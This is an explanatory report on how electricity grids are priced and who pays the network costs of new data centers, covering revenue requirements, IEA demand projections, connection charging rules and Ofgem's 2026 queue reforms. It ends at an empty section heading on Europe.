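# Grid upgrades by 2035 and who pays for the network costs of data centers

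## How electricity networks are built and how their cost reaches a bill

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, projected in its *World Energy Outlook 2026* that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level. The agency warned that this growth is straining power grids and disrupting equipment supplies, and called for more investment in grids (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026).

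A data center is a building, or a group of buildings on one site, full of computers that store data and run software, including artificial intelligence. The largest draw as much power as a city. Data center owners pay for their electricity, but the lines that serve data centers usually serve other customers too, and the companies that own those lines recover the cost from all their customers together. Pricing rules determine whether a household pays for a line that a data center needed. Regulators wrote many of these rules when demand grew slowly and few customers were this big.

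### Lines, substations and the busiest hour

Electricity reaches most customers through two networks. The transmission network, made up of high-voltage lines and substations, carries power over long distances from power plants to the edge of a town. The distribution network then carries it at lower voltage to homes and shops. Substations connect the two networks. They contain transformers, which raise or lower the voltage, and circuit breakers, which disconnect a faulty line before it damages the rest of the network.

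Transmission lines run at high voltage to lose less energy as heat. The power a line carries is the voltage times the current, while the heat it gives off grows with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a line needs a tenth of the current to carry the same power and loses a hundredth as much energy as heat. High-voltage equipment is expensive and takes up space, so it makes sense only for moving large amounts of power. Houses connect to the lower-voltage distribution network, but a large data center often connects directly to transmission through its own substation and may not use the neighborhood wires at all.

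Power is the rate at which a customer draws electricity, measured in megawatts (MW), and energy is the amount the customer uses over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A data center that draws 100 MW for an hour uses 100 MWh. If it does so for all 8,760 hours of a year, it uses 876,000 MWh, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. A terawatt-hour is a million MWh, so the IEA's figure for 2030 is equivalent to an average draw of about 114,000 MW.

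A household's meter mostly counts energy, but the cost of a network depends mainly on power. Wires and transformers overheat if they carry too much, so engineers size them for the highest flow they expect in the year, plus enough spare capacity that losing one major line does not black out the area. Suppose two towns each use 876,000 MWh a year. One draws a steady 100 MW, while the other averages 100 MW but reaches 250 MW on a cold evening. The second needs two and a half times the capacity for the same energy, and much of that capacity sits idle for most of the year.

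For shared lines, the most important measure of a customer's demand is its coincident peak, which is how much power it draws at the hour when the whole system's demand is highest. A large factory that runs only at night can add little to that peak. Data centers tend to run at a fairly steady level around the clock, so they draw close to their usual power during the peak hour.

Steady demand also benefits other customers, because it spreads the network's cost over more electricity. Suppose a network costs $100 million a year and can carry 1,000 MW. If customers use half of that capacity on average, they take about 4.4 million MWh a year, and the network costs them about $23 per MWh. If they use 80 percent, they take about 7 million MWh, and the cost falls to about $14 per MWh.

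### Why a regulator sets the price

Economists call an electricity network a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve an area more cheaply than two could. A second set of power lines beside the first would double the cost without reaching any new customers. But because customers have no alternative, an unregulated company could charge them far more than its costs. Governments therefore either own the network or control the prices of a company that they give the sole right to serve an area. That company must serve everyone in the area, and in exchange the regulator lets it collect enough to cover reasonable costs and earn a return.

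The return has to be high enough to attract capital. Jamison, in *Rate of Return*, adds a separate test, fairness to investors, and gives an example of how a regulator could meet the first test but not the second. If equipment prices fall, the regulator could be tempted to set prices high enough to finance new, cheaper equipment but too low to pay off what the company has already built.

The fairness test matters for data centers because once a company has sensibly built a line, its other customers may have to keep paying for it even if the data center that prompted it never opens. The unpaid cost of such equipment is called a stranded cost.

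### The revenue requirement

The yearly sum that a regulator lets a network company collect from its customers is the company's revenue requirement. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a training text from the association of American state utility regulators, gives the standard formula. In words:

revenue requirement = (asset value × allowed return) + depreciation + operating costs + taxes

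The asset value, which regulators call the rate base, is what the company originally paid for its equipment minus the depreciation so far. According to CAREC's *How do you determine the revenue requirement?*, a guide from a Central Asian cooperation program, the rate base includes the transmission and distribution network, buildings, any power plants the company owns, and some deferred costs, such as those from extraordinary weather damage. The allowed return pays lenders and shareholders. Depreciation returns the original cost to the company in yearly installments. Operating costs include wages, repairs and administration.

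Say a company spends $1 billion on a transmission project. The regulator allows a return of 7.5 percent, and the company depreciates the project in equal amounts over 40 years. In the first year the return is $75 million (7.5 percent of $1 billion) and the depreciation is $25 million ($1 billion divided by 40). The project adds $100 million to that year's revenue requirement, before operating costs and taxes.

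In the second year the asset value is $975 million, so the return falls to about $73.1 million and the total to $98.1 million. The total keeps falling by just under $1.9 million a year, reaching $26.9 million in year 40. Over the whole period customers pay back the $1 billion plus about $1.54 billion in returns. Like mortgage payments, these payments are spread over decades, so they are worth less at the start than their sum. Discounted at 7.5 percent a year, they are worth exactly $1 billion. One extra percentage point of return costs customers $10 million in the first year and $205 million over 40 years. NARUC counts the rate of return among the most controversial issues regulators face.

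A rate like 7.5 percent is usually an average of the interest the company pays lenders and the return its shareholders expect. The company might borrow half the money at 5 percent and raise the other half from shareholders who expect 10 percent. Only the shareholders' return is taxable profit. In this example, that return is $50 million in the first year, and at the US federal tax rate of 21 percent, the company would have to collect about $13 million more to leave its shareholders that amount after tax.

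The formula also gives companies a reason to build. They earn a return on equipment but not on operating costs, so shareholders can prefer a new line to a cheaper fix that lets an existing line carry more power. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect, after the two who described it in 1962. It gives regulators good reason to ask what else a company considered, even if a given line may be necessary.

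The company does not automatically get its money. IPU-MSU (2017), a handout from the Institute of Public Utilities at Michigan State University, describes the return as "authorized (not guaranteed)". A regulator can disallow spending, and the shareholders then bear the loss. American commissions generally let a company recover what it spent prudently on equipment that is, in NARUC's phrase, "used and useful".

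A commission can add a project to the asset value during construction, in which case customers start paying before the line carries any power. Otherwise, the company usually adds the financing costs it incurs during construction to the asset value and recovers them later. If a customer contributes money towards equipment, the company usually leaves that equipment out of the asset value and earns no return on it.

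The regulator calculates the price by dividing the revenue requirement by expected usage, and a data center changes both. For example, a network company with a revenue requirement of $1 billion that delivers 20 million MWh a year charges an average of $50 per MWh. Suppose it builds the $1 billion project for a new data center, and its requirement rises to $1.1 billion. If the data center uses 3.5 million MWh a year (about what a 500 MW site uses at 80 percent of its capacity), the average price falls to $46.80. If the owner builds only part of the site and it uses 1 million MWh, the average price rises to $52.40. A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay $32 less a year in the first case and $24 more in the second. The price would stay at $50 if the data center used 2 million MWh, because the requirement and usage would both grow by a tenth.

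Few customers pay these averages. Regulators group customers who pay under the same price schedule into customer classes, such as residential or large industrial, and cost allocation determines how much of the revenue requirement each class bears.

### What is on a household bill

A household bill has five main parts, although many suppliers fold several of them into one price per kilowatt-hour (a thousandth of a MWh).

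| Part of the bill | What it pays for | How a data center can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Generating the electricity | Extra demand brings costlier plants into use and can raise the wholesale price |
| Capacity | Keeping power plants and other resources available for peak hours | A higher expected peak can raise the capacity price |
| Transmission | Long-distance lines and substations | New lines add to the revenue requirement; extra usage spreads it more widely |
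| Distribution | The local network | Little, if the data center connects straight to transmission; more, if it connects locally |
| Taxes and levies | Sales taxes and public programs, such as help for low-income customers | Indirectly: a percentage tax rises with the bill, while a fixed levy spreads over more usage |

Regulators use slightly finer cost categories than these. The cost allocation manual of the Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises regulators, also has categories for line losses, billing and customer service, and administration. Most bills include these costs in the other charges.

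Not every customer has a separate capacity charge. In parts of the United States, one regulated company still owns both the power plants and the wires, and a single revenue requirement covers the cost of both. There, a data center that needs a new gas plant affects household bills through the formula above. Where generators compete, it affects bills through market prices, which can change much faster.

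Households also pay differently from large loads, meaning single customers whose demand is big enough to need their own connection study or price terms. NARUC distinguishes a fixed monthly customer charge, an energy charge per kilowatt-hour, and a demand charge for the customer's highest draw, which the meter usually records over 15, 30 or 60 minutes. Households typically pay the first two, so they pay for the network mostly through the price of each unit they use, even though the network's cost barely changes from month to month. A data center typically pays a demand charge as well. That charge tracks the cost of the network better than an energy charge does, but imperfectly, because a customer's highest draw may not come in the hour when the whole system peaks.

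### Who decides

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale markets and the rates for interstate transmission. State commissions set the retail prices of investor-owned utilities, including distribution charges, and generally must let those utilities pass FERC-approved transmission rates on to customers. Most of Texas is on a separate grid, where the state commission also regulates transmission. City-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives mostly set their own prices.

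Regional grid operators also affect what customers pay. PJM Interconnection, for example, runs the wholesale market and plans the transmission network across all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM owns none of the lines, but its planners can conclude that the region needs a new one, and customers may then have to pay for it even if their state's utility commission never asked for it.

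A state commission normally settles prices in a rate case, a proceeding much like a trial. The company files its costs, and consumer advocates, industrial customers and others can challenge them through testimony and cross-examination. Many cases end in a settlement, while others go on to the courts. NARUC points out that dividing the revenue requirement among customer classes is zero-sum. If households bear 30 percent and commercial customers 40 percent, industry has to bear the other 30 percent. NARUC also observes that utilities generally care more about how much revenue they can collect in total than about how regulators divide it among classes. A company that is sure of collecting its full revenue requirement has no strong reason to fight over how much comes from data centers and how much from households.

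Some costs reach bills without a full rate case. Under a formula rate, which is common for American transmission, the company updates its prices each year using a method the regulator has already approved. A rider is a surcharge for one specified cost. Both spare customers a sudden jump after years of fixed prices. According to NARUC, the drawback of riders is that companies have less incentive to keep a cost down when they are certain to recover it.

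In European countries, national regulators approve network charges or the method for setting them. Britain's regulator, Ofgem, caps what network companies can earn for several years at a time. In China, two companies owned by the central government, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run most of the network. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, regulates what they charge. Its method also starts from permitted costs plus a return. But because the state both owns the companies and sets their prices, it can take part of the cost of a new line out of their profits and pass only the rest on to customers' bills.

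### Whoever causes a cost, or whoever benefits

Nearly every dispute over these costs involves two principles. Cost causation holds that whoever causes a cost should pay it, and the beneficiary-pays principle holds that whoever gains from an investment should pay in proportion to the gain. NARUC lists both among its guidelines for setting rates, the second as "matching benefits with costs". The two principles often assign a cost to the same customer. For example, when a network company builds a short line that only one data center will ever use, that data center causes the cost and receives all the benefit.

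Charging whoever causes a cost and charging whoever benefits from it give different results when other customers can also use the line. Suppose a network is full at its peak and a data center asks for another 100 MW. Transmission capacity is added in large steps, and the smallest sensible upgrade is a $1 billion project that adds 500 MW. Nobody would have built it without the data center, so on a strict reading of cost causation the data center pays the full first-year cost of $100 million. Yet it uses only a fifth of the new capacity. If benefit is measured by share of capacity, the data center pays $20 million and other customers pay the remaining $80 million, in return for room to grow and perhaps fewer outages.

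Ratepayers, meaning here households and small businesses that pay a regulated utility's charges, tend to do better when a data center pays the full cost of the network upgrade it needs. This approach can also be more efficient, because owners of planned data centers can often choose between sites, and the charge gives them a reason to choose one where the network has room. Long-established households cannot respond to a charge in this way.

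Which customer "caused" an upgrade depends on who arrived last. Existing customers had already filled the network, and the upgrade would have been unnecessary if any group of them had used 100 MW less. If the same growth came from thousands of families buying electric cars, the company would normally spread the cost over all its customers. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) lists industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning alongside data centers as drivers of growth, and a large transmission line may serve all of them. If the first new customer pays for the whole upgrade, the second can also use the spare 400 MW for free, unless the rules provide for a refund.

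Paying by benefit avoids that problem, but the benefits are hard to estimate. A line may last 40 years or more, and its value to a town depends on fuel prices, new power plants and population over that whole time, as well as on how much an avoided blackout is worth. Companies and consumer advocates can commission models that produce widely different estimates. Households may also pay for a benefit they never asked for, years before it arrives, and it may never arrive if the expected growth happens elsewhere.

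Regulators combine the two principles with others. NARUC's list also includes averaging costs across customers, avoiding discrimination, and gradualism, which means keeping rates stable enough that no group faces a sudden jump. Even when a commission is sure who caused a cost, it may take several years to move it onto that customer's bill.

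## What the International Energy Agency said in November 2026

The IEA published the *World Energy Outlook 2026* on November 19, during an energy crisis that followed a conflict in the Middle East. In *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?*, an article for the research organization World Resources Institute, Boshell (2026) writes that countries that depend on imported fossil fuels are moving faster towards electricity and energy they can produce at home. Boshell adds that electricity demand is surging, with data centers one of several causes, and that grids are struggling to keep up.

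In Kitson's account, the agency asked for an urgent increase in grid investment but gave no amount or date. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), a longer summary on a small Irish news site, gives no deadline for upgrades either. Neither article reports any advice from the agency on who should pay, or any warning about household bills or the communities near new lines. A government could charge data centers, other customers or taxpayers and still follow the advice as reported.

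In its release on *Electricity 2026*, its February report on power markets, the IEA said that household electricity prices in many countries have risen faster than incomes since 2019. That comparison doesn't single out data centers, and the period includes the jump in gas prices around Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which raised bills even in places with hardly any data centers.

### What a date in a scenario means

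Kitson's headline was that data center emissions "will" rise by 70 percent by 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) more carefully reports that data centers "could" use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year under the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. Euronews' wording is better because the agency doesn't present its scenarios as predictions. IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), which introduced the previous year's Outlook, describes several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast".

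The 2025 edition had three main scenarios, and a date such as 2035 does not mean the same thing in all of them. Two project forward from present conditions. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *World Energy Outlook 2025*, the Current Policies Scenario is based on policies and regulations already in place, while the Stated Policies Scenario considers a broader range of policies. In both, a figure for 2035, such as the length of new line built by then, is what the modelers project from these policies rather than a deadline.

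The third scenario, Net Zero Emissions by 2050, works backwards from a goal, so its dates are closer to deadlines. IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) also had a pathway to universal energy access, in which the roughly 730 million people who now live without electricity would all have it by 2035. Meeting that target will require a lot of new distribution lines, but it has nothing to do with data centers.

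The agency's best-known figure for the length of lines also depends on a goal. IEA's 2023 release *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link* called for adding or replacing 80 million kilometers of lines by 2040, a length equal to the whole existing grid. The agency thought countries would need this much to achieve all their national climate and energy goals, so a country that gives up on its goals would need less.

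These scenarios are of little help to a regulator deciding on a particular power line. A network company has to show that its own area needs the line, and a worldwide total is not evidence that a given data center will open there.

### How much of the growth comes from data centers

O'Sullivan puts 1,000 TWh at about 3 percent of the world's electricity demand in 2030, which implies a total of about 33,000 TWh. *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, Down To Earth's article on *Electricity 2026*, gives the agency's growth rate as 3.6 percent a year. At that rate, demand five years earlier was about 28,000 TWh, and the increase by 2030 is about 5,400 TWh. Data centers, whose use doubles from about 500 TWh to 1,000 TWh, account for about 9 percent of that increase. The agency itself estimated less than 10 percent in the 2025 Outlook.

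So more than nine-tenths of the growth comes from other uses. Emerging economies account for nearly 80 percent of the additional consumption through 2030, according to REGlobal's list of highlights from *Electricity 2026*. Down To Earth reports that demand in India is growing by 6.4 percent a year.

Air conditioning adds more to peak demand than its energy use would suggest. According to the IIR, the agency's 2025 Outlook projected that peak demand would rise by 40 percent, mainly because of cooling. If a city's new air conditioners add 100 MW at the peak but run for the equivalent of only 1,000 hours a year, they need as much network capacity as a data center that draws a steady 100 MW, but use about a ninth as much energy.

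Data center demand is concentrated in a few places. According to the IIR, the agency expected it to double by 2030 only in the United States, China and the European Union. O'Sullivan reports that the agency used satellite measurements to identify 93 large AI data centers under construction. They will need about 50 gigawatts (GW) of power, roughly Great Britain's peak demand, or an average of about 540 MW per site. O'Sullivan adds that in several major markets, the data centers that companies have announced would draw more than the current peak of the entire local system. Companies may never build some of them. Still, a network company in such a market could get nearly all its growth from a few customers, while one in a fast-growing Indian city may have almost no data centers to plan for.

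Capacity also grows faster than energy use. O'Sullivan says 120 GW of new data center capacity is expected by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for servers designed for AI. An extra 500 TWh a year is an average draw of 57 GW, so if both figures are right, the new sites will use a little under half of their capacity on average in 2030. Some will open late in the year, and owners often ask for more power than they need at first. The network company may still have to build for the full amount. If it recovers the cost through a price per MWh, it will collect about half of what it would from sites running at full power.

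The agency expects demand to keep growing after 2030. According to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, the agency projects that electricity use in 2050 will be nearly double today's. This growth makes a new line less likely to stay unused for its whole life, because other customers could eventually use the capacity that a failed data center leaves behind. But those customers would have to be nearby, and a line through open country to a single large site may not pass many of them.

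### How much investment the agency wants

The agency gave more specific investment figures in February in *Electricity 2026* (2026), which extended its usual three-year outlook to five years and added chapters on grids and flexibility, meaning the ability of power plants, batteries and customers to adjust when supply or demand changes. Energize's *Rising electricity demand exposes global grid investment shortfall* reports the main figures. Annual grid investment worldwide would have to rise from about $400 billion to about $600 billion by 2030 to meet projected demand. More than 2,500 GW of projects were stuck waiting for a connection, including renewable power plants, storage and large consumers such as data centers.

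Investment would have to rise by half even though demand rises by only about a fifth, because investment pays for what companies add or replace in a given year, not for the whole network that serves demand. For example, a network company might spend $1 billion a year replacing old equipment and $1 billion on expansion. If it has to expand twice as fast, its total spending rises from $2 billion to $3 billion, even though the network itself grows by only a few percent a year.

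BalticWind.EU (2025), writing on the previous Outlook, reported the agency's estimate that investment in data centers would reach $580 billion in 2025, well above global spending on grids. National Sustainability News' *Energy investment to reach $3.4tr*, on the agency's *World Energy Investment 2026*, puts spending on renewable power at around $665 billion in 2026. Grid spending of $400 billion would be about 12 percent of all energy investment.

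In the earlier example, a $1 billion project added $100 million to the first year's revenue requirement. At that rate, a year's investment of $600 billion would add roughly $60 billion. Spread evenly over 33,000 TWh, this would raise bills by about $1.80 per MWh, or $18 a year for a household that uses 10 MWh. Each further year of investment would add another charge, while payments for older equipment gradually ended.

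The increase from $400 billion to $600 billion accounts for $6 of that $18. If data centers caused 9 percent of the increase, in line with their share of demand growth, they would account for about 55 cents per household. These figures are world averages, but the costs fall on customers of the companies that build the lines, and a single data center project can change their bills by far more.

Estimates that run to 2035 are larger. pv Europe reports an estimate from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), a separate intergovernmental body, that annual investment in transmission and distribution would have to rise from $500 billion in 2025 to around $1 trillion over 2026–2035. IRENA's figure is for a scenario in which the world moves quickly from fossil fuels to electricity, so it isn't a direct check on the IEA's. The two agencies also use different figures for current investment,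 which suggests that they don't count quite the same things.

*Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035* (Das, 2026) describes a special report in which the IEA estimated how far countries could switch to electricity with technologies that are already cost-effective. Electricity's share of the energy that people and businesses use could rise from 23 percent to about 35 percent by 2035. If total energy use stayed the same, electricity use would grow by about half. BalticWind.EU reports that the 2025 Outlook showed electricity demand rising by 40 to 50 percent by 2035. Electric cars, heating and industry would drive most of such a rise, and the networks would need upgrades even if AI companies stopped building data centers.

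### Getting more out of existing lines

Latief (2026), in *IEA urges grid and flexibility plan to meet electricity boom*, reported that the agency called in February for a "fast and efficient" expansion of both grids and flexibility. CTC Global's *IEA* cites an estimate from *Electricity 2026* that regulatory changes and better technology could free up 1,200 to 1,600 GW of capacity on existing networks worldwide. CTC Global makes power-line cables, so it has an interest in the subject, but the estimate is the agency's.

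Technology would provide 450 to 700 GW of that total. Operators normally limit the flow on a line to what it can carry safely in hot, still weather. Sensors that measure the line's temperature let them send more power on cool or windy days. Other devices shift power from full lines to lines with spare capacity. Changes in regulation would provide the rest, roughly 750 to 900 GW, for example by letting customers connect sooner if they agree to use less power when the network is full.

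The total equals about half to two-thirds of the projects stuck in queues. Fewer projects than that could connect, because spare capacity in one region can't serve a project in another. Still, these measures are usually much quicker than building a line, and often cheaper. A regulator may have to require them, because network companies have an incentive to build new lines instead.

### Why the data center is ready before the line

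O'Sullivan gives typical build times but doesn't attribute them to the agency. A data center takes two or three years. A high-voltage line or a new substation takes about twice as long, and a larger plan to expand a grid can take 10 to 15 years. CTC Global also says major transmission projects take a decade or more in many regions.

Most of the difference comes before construction. A data center needs one site and usually one main set of local permits, while a transmission line may cross hundreds of properties and several local jurisdictions. The company building the line must first study what the network needs and choose a route. It then negotiates with landowners and applies for permits, which opponents can challenge in court. One unresolved stretch can delay the entire line, because the line can't carry power until every section is connected.

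Equipment is the other cause of delay. O'Sullivan reports that power transformers used to arrive 6 to 12 months after an order and now take 24 to 48 months, or up to five years for the largest types. Manufacturers of transformers, cables and switchgear (the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits) have full order books, and copper is scarce. Data centers also add to the shortage directly, because they need their own transformers and switchgear.

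Suppose an owner decides in January 2027 to build a data center that needs a new line. At these speeds, the building is ready between January 2029 and January 2030 and the line between January 2031 and January 2033, so the data center waits two or three years for the line. Suppose the line also needs a transformer that takes four years to arrive. If the network company orders it immediately, it arrives in January 2031, in time for even the fastest line. If the company waits two years for its permits before ordering, the transformer arrives in January 2033, and a line that was otherwise ready in 2031 can't be used for two years.

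Ordering transformers early is valuable, but it means spending money before anyone knows whether the data center will go ahead. If the data center's owner cancels, the utility may be able to use a standard transformer elsewhere, but one built for an unusual site could become a stranded cost. Without a contract that makes the owner pay, the utility can ask its regulator to let it recover the money from other customers.

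Waiting is expensive for the owner too. If a data center costs $10 billion and financing costs 7.5 percent a year, two idle years cost $1.5 billion, more than the whole $1 billion transmission project in the earlier example. The owner may gladly pay for the entire line if it comes sooner. Some owners build their own power plants instead.

The delay also makes the queues longer. A data center owner who doesn't know which network company will be quickest has good reason to apply to several and build at only one site. Developers of power plants do the same. The 2,500 GW in the agency's count is therefore a poor guide to what will be built. Data centers would make up less than 5 percent of it even if all 120 GW of the capacity expected by 2030 were in the queue. The rest of the queue can still affect them, because a power plant can't supply them while it waits for a connection.

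### How reliable the projections are

Critics have faulted the IEA's projections for opposite reasons. For many years solar power grew much faster than in the agency's main scenarios, and researchers criticized the agency for underestimating renewables. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, complained that the agency was too quick to predict falling demand for fossil fuels, and threatened to withdraw the United States from it. The 2025 Outlook brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which assumes less change and which the agency had dropped in 2020.

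The agency usually answers that a scenario is not a forecast. That is a fair reply to someone who treats 1,000 TWh as a promise, but it is less convincing as a defense of the call for investment, because a network company that builds for the scenario spends money that its customers have to pay back whether or not the demand arrives. The 2026 edition was also written at a difficult time for projections. In *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) quotes the edition on the "profound uncertainty" created by the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz.

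The satellite count is the strongest evidence on data centers because it covers sites where construction has begun. The 93 large sites account for about 50 GW of the 120 GW expected by 2030. Smaller sites under construction would raise that figure, but tens of gigawatts are probably still only planned. To open by 2030, a data center that takes three years to build can start as late as 2027, while a power line that takes six years would have had to start in 2024.

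## Who pays to connect a data center to the grid

A data center's owner has to apply for a connection before the network company builds a line, and usually has to wait behind earlier applicants. Applying costs little, but the costs become large when the company orders equipment. The rules on connection charges determine how much of that cost the owner pays and how much the company recovers from its other customers.

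### From application to first power

The data center's owner first tells the network company where the site is, how much power it will need and when. Engineers add this demand to a computer model of the network and check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when a major nearby line is out of service. For a large data center, they may also simulate how its electronics would react in the first fraction of a second after a fault, because hundreds of megawatts of demand switching off at once can disturb the whole grid.

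The applicant pays for these studies. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator in the central United States, charges a large load a non-refundable $10,000 and a $100,000 deposit, plus another $200,000 if the load needs the more detailed simulation. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of building a data center, which Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a British consultation on connection rules, puts at an average of £9.5 million per MW, or £950 million for a 100 MW site.

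The network company then offers a connection date and estimates the cost. If the owner accepts, the site gets a place in the queue and the company reserves capacity for it. If the owner never builds, applicants further back in the queue may have waited, or paid for an upgrade, unnecessarily.

Before work starts, the grid company usually asks the data center's owner for security, meaning cash or a bank guarantee that it can draw on if the owner pulls out. Security for the full cost of the works leaves the risk with the owner, but if it covers only part, other customers may have to pay the rest as a stranded cost.

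The data center's owner pays the connection charge during construction, often in stages. If the charge is based on the actual cost, the owner also pays for overruns. If the grid company quoted a fixed price, its shareholders pay for overruns or, if the regulator approves, its other customers do.

The last step is energization, when the company switches on the supply. The owner gets back any remaining security and starts paying to use the network. Many American large-load tariffs set minimum payments, because data centers often draw less power at first than the company built the network to supply.

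### Shallow and deep charges

Under shallow charging, a new customer pays only for its own link to the existing network. Under deep charging, it also pays for reinforcement further into the network, such as a bigger transformer at a substation it shares with a town. Many systems fall in between, for example by charging the customer for part of the reinforcement, in proportion to the capacity it will use.

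Suppose a data center asks for 200 MW, and its own link costs $50 million. The network company must also reinforce a shared line for $150 million, which adds 400 MW of capacity, twice what the data center needs. As in the earlier examples, the company already collects $1 billion a year for delivering 20 million MWh, and every $100 million it invests adds about $10 million to the first year's revenue requirement. The data center uses 1.4 million MWh a year and pays the same average price as everyone else. Before it arrives, a household that uses 10 MWh a year pays $500 for the network.

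| Rule | Connection charge | Cost left for all customers | Household pays per year if the data center opens | Household pays per year if it never opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | $50 million | $150 million | $474 | $508 |
| Shared by capacity | $125 million | $75 million | $471 | $504 |
| Deep | $200 million | None | $467 | $500 |

The last column assumes that the owner paid the connection charge and the company finished the works before the project failed. The owner's bill is four times as high under deep charging as under shallow charging, while the household's differs by only about $7 a year. If the data center opens, the household gains under all three rules because the data center helps pay for the existing network. But if the reinforcement cost $1 billion, shallow charging would raise the household's bill to $514 even with the data center running at its expected level.

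Deep charging makes owners pay for the upgrades they cause, so it steers them towards sites with spare capacity. It also protects other customers from stranded costs. But the owner pays for work it can't control, since the network company designs the reinforcement, and the bill can depend on who happened to apply a month earlier. The owner also pays twice in a sense, because in this example it funds the whole upgrade and then pays about $65 million a year in ordinary network charges, which cover equipment that older customers use too.

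Shallow charging is more predictable and makes connections affordable for smaller customers. Britain moved its distribution networks to shallow charging for most new demand in April 2023, partly to make it cheaper to connect electric car chargers and heat pumps. Data centers that connect to those networks also benefit, although they can still face an extra charge if the reinforcement is very expensive.

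Network companies have their own reason to prefer shallow charging, since they usually earn no return on equipment a customer has paid for.

### Why the queue is longer than real demand

In Great Britain, the queue to draw power from the grid grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Ofgem attributes about 73 GW of that to roughly 315 data center projects, compared with national peak demand of 45 GW. In December 2026, the regulator counted 75.8 GW across 373 projects, according to *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (Campbell, 2026), an article for the campaign group Foxglove. Only 8.2 GW of that is due to connect by 2030.

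Developers are very unlikely to build all 73 GW of data centers. Doing so would cost £693 billion at Ofgem's average cost, or about 23 percent of the United Kingdom's yearly economic output. For comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026, according to an estimate cited in the consultation.

Part of the explanation is the price of land. A site with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than the same field without them, and until now a place in the queue has cost little to get and keep. Some developers never intend to build, and secure the land, permission and connection only to sell them as a package to a company that runs data centers. There are many sellers and few buyers, but a developer with ten sites may need to sell only one to make a profit. Ofgem also found that at least 9 GW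 of data center projects in the transmission queue had originally applied as batteries and switched between May 2024 and August 2025.

Companies that do intend to build also inflate the queue. An owner who needs one 300 MW data center but applies in five places adds 1,500 MW to the queue, and each network company sees only a 300 MW request that looks genuine.

These applications can make a new line look necessary when it isn't. Suppose a substation has 400 MW to spare and three developers ask for 200 MW each, one after another. The first two use up the spare capacity, so engineers conclude that the third needs a $150 million upgrade. If the first developer only wants to sell the land and never finds a buyer, the third could have connected without any upgrade. Under deep charging, the third developer pays for the unneeded equipment or gives up, while under shallow charging all the network's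 customers pay for it.

### Deposits and readiness tests

In July 2026 Ofgem proposed two remedies for data centers, both of which would also apply to projects already in the queue. One is a refundable fee for projects above 40 MW, set at 2.5 to 7.5 percent of the average cost of building a data center. The developer of a 100 MW project would pay between £23.8 million and £71.3 million when accepting a connection offer. It would get the money back when the connection is energized, but lose it if it withdrew the project.

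A developer with ten 100 MW sites who hopes to sell one would have to put up £237.5 million even at the lowest fee, and would lose about £214 million of it on the other nine. Such a developer would probably keep only the best sites. According to *Ofgem's Curate consultation*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a developer would also forfeit the fee if it reduced the capacity it had asked for, which discourages asking for more than it needs.

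The other remedy is a series of readiness tests. At set stages, the developer would have to show that it has a credible customer for the computing, has ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, and has the money and skills to finish. A project that failed a test could lose its place.

Most respondents to an earlier request for views supported some kind of fee, but only 18 backed a flat fee that the developer gets back at the end. Another 31 backed a fee returned in installments as the project advances, and 36 backed one that starts small and grows. Ofgem chose the flat fee because it is simple to run and the hardest for a speculator to pay at the start. It does less than the other designs to clear out projects that fail later, because a developer who has already put up £23.8 million, and will lose it all by leaving, has good reason to stay in the queue.

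The fee also lowers returns for serious developers, because they can't use the money while they wait for a connection. Ofgem modeled a 100 MW data center that would earn 14.7 percent a year without a fee. The return falls to 14.5 percent with the lowest fee and a connection in 2029, and to 13 percent with the highest fee and a connection in 2035. The fee therefore costs developers more the longer they wait, and they usually don't cause the delay. Ofgem assumed that developers would pay in cash, but a bank guarantee could cost them less.

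Lawyers who advise developers are more worried. Addleshaw Goddard notes the fee could fall due before a project has secured all its land and planning rights. Slaughter and May's *Pay to Stay* (2026) predicts the reform will probably become an "outright cull" of the queue.

Yet some projects might have to put up less money than they do now. Customers connecting to Britain's transmission network generally have to provide security for the full cost of their connection works. In an Ofgem sample of 19 data centers, this security averaged 11.2 percent of the cost of building the data center, with a median of 7.9 percent. A separate reform, which an industry panel unanimously recommended in July 2026, would cut the initial security to an average of 0.2 percent. Adding the highest proposed fee would bring the total to about 7.7 percent, slightly below the current median.

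Security covers the cost of works that a canceled project leaves behind, while the fee is meant to keep weak projects out. If Ofgem approves both reforms, a developer who drops out would still owe its share of the cost of the works, but the network company would hold much less security against that debt. If the developer were a small company with no other assets, other customers would be less protected.

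There is little evidence yet on how well deposits work. Ofgem cites fees of about €40,000 per MW in Spain, $50,000 in Texas and $70,000 at a utility in Georgia, all far below its own range. It understands that the Spanish fee has had limited effect on the queue, and the two American fees are recent. Ofgem planned to decide on its own fee later in 2026. A 2025 law gave Ofgem and the government streamlined powers to change connection rules until December 2028, according to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026).

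### Priority and price in Europe

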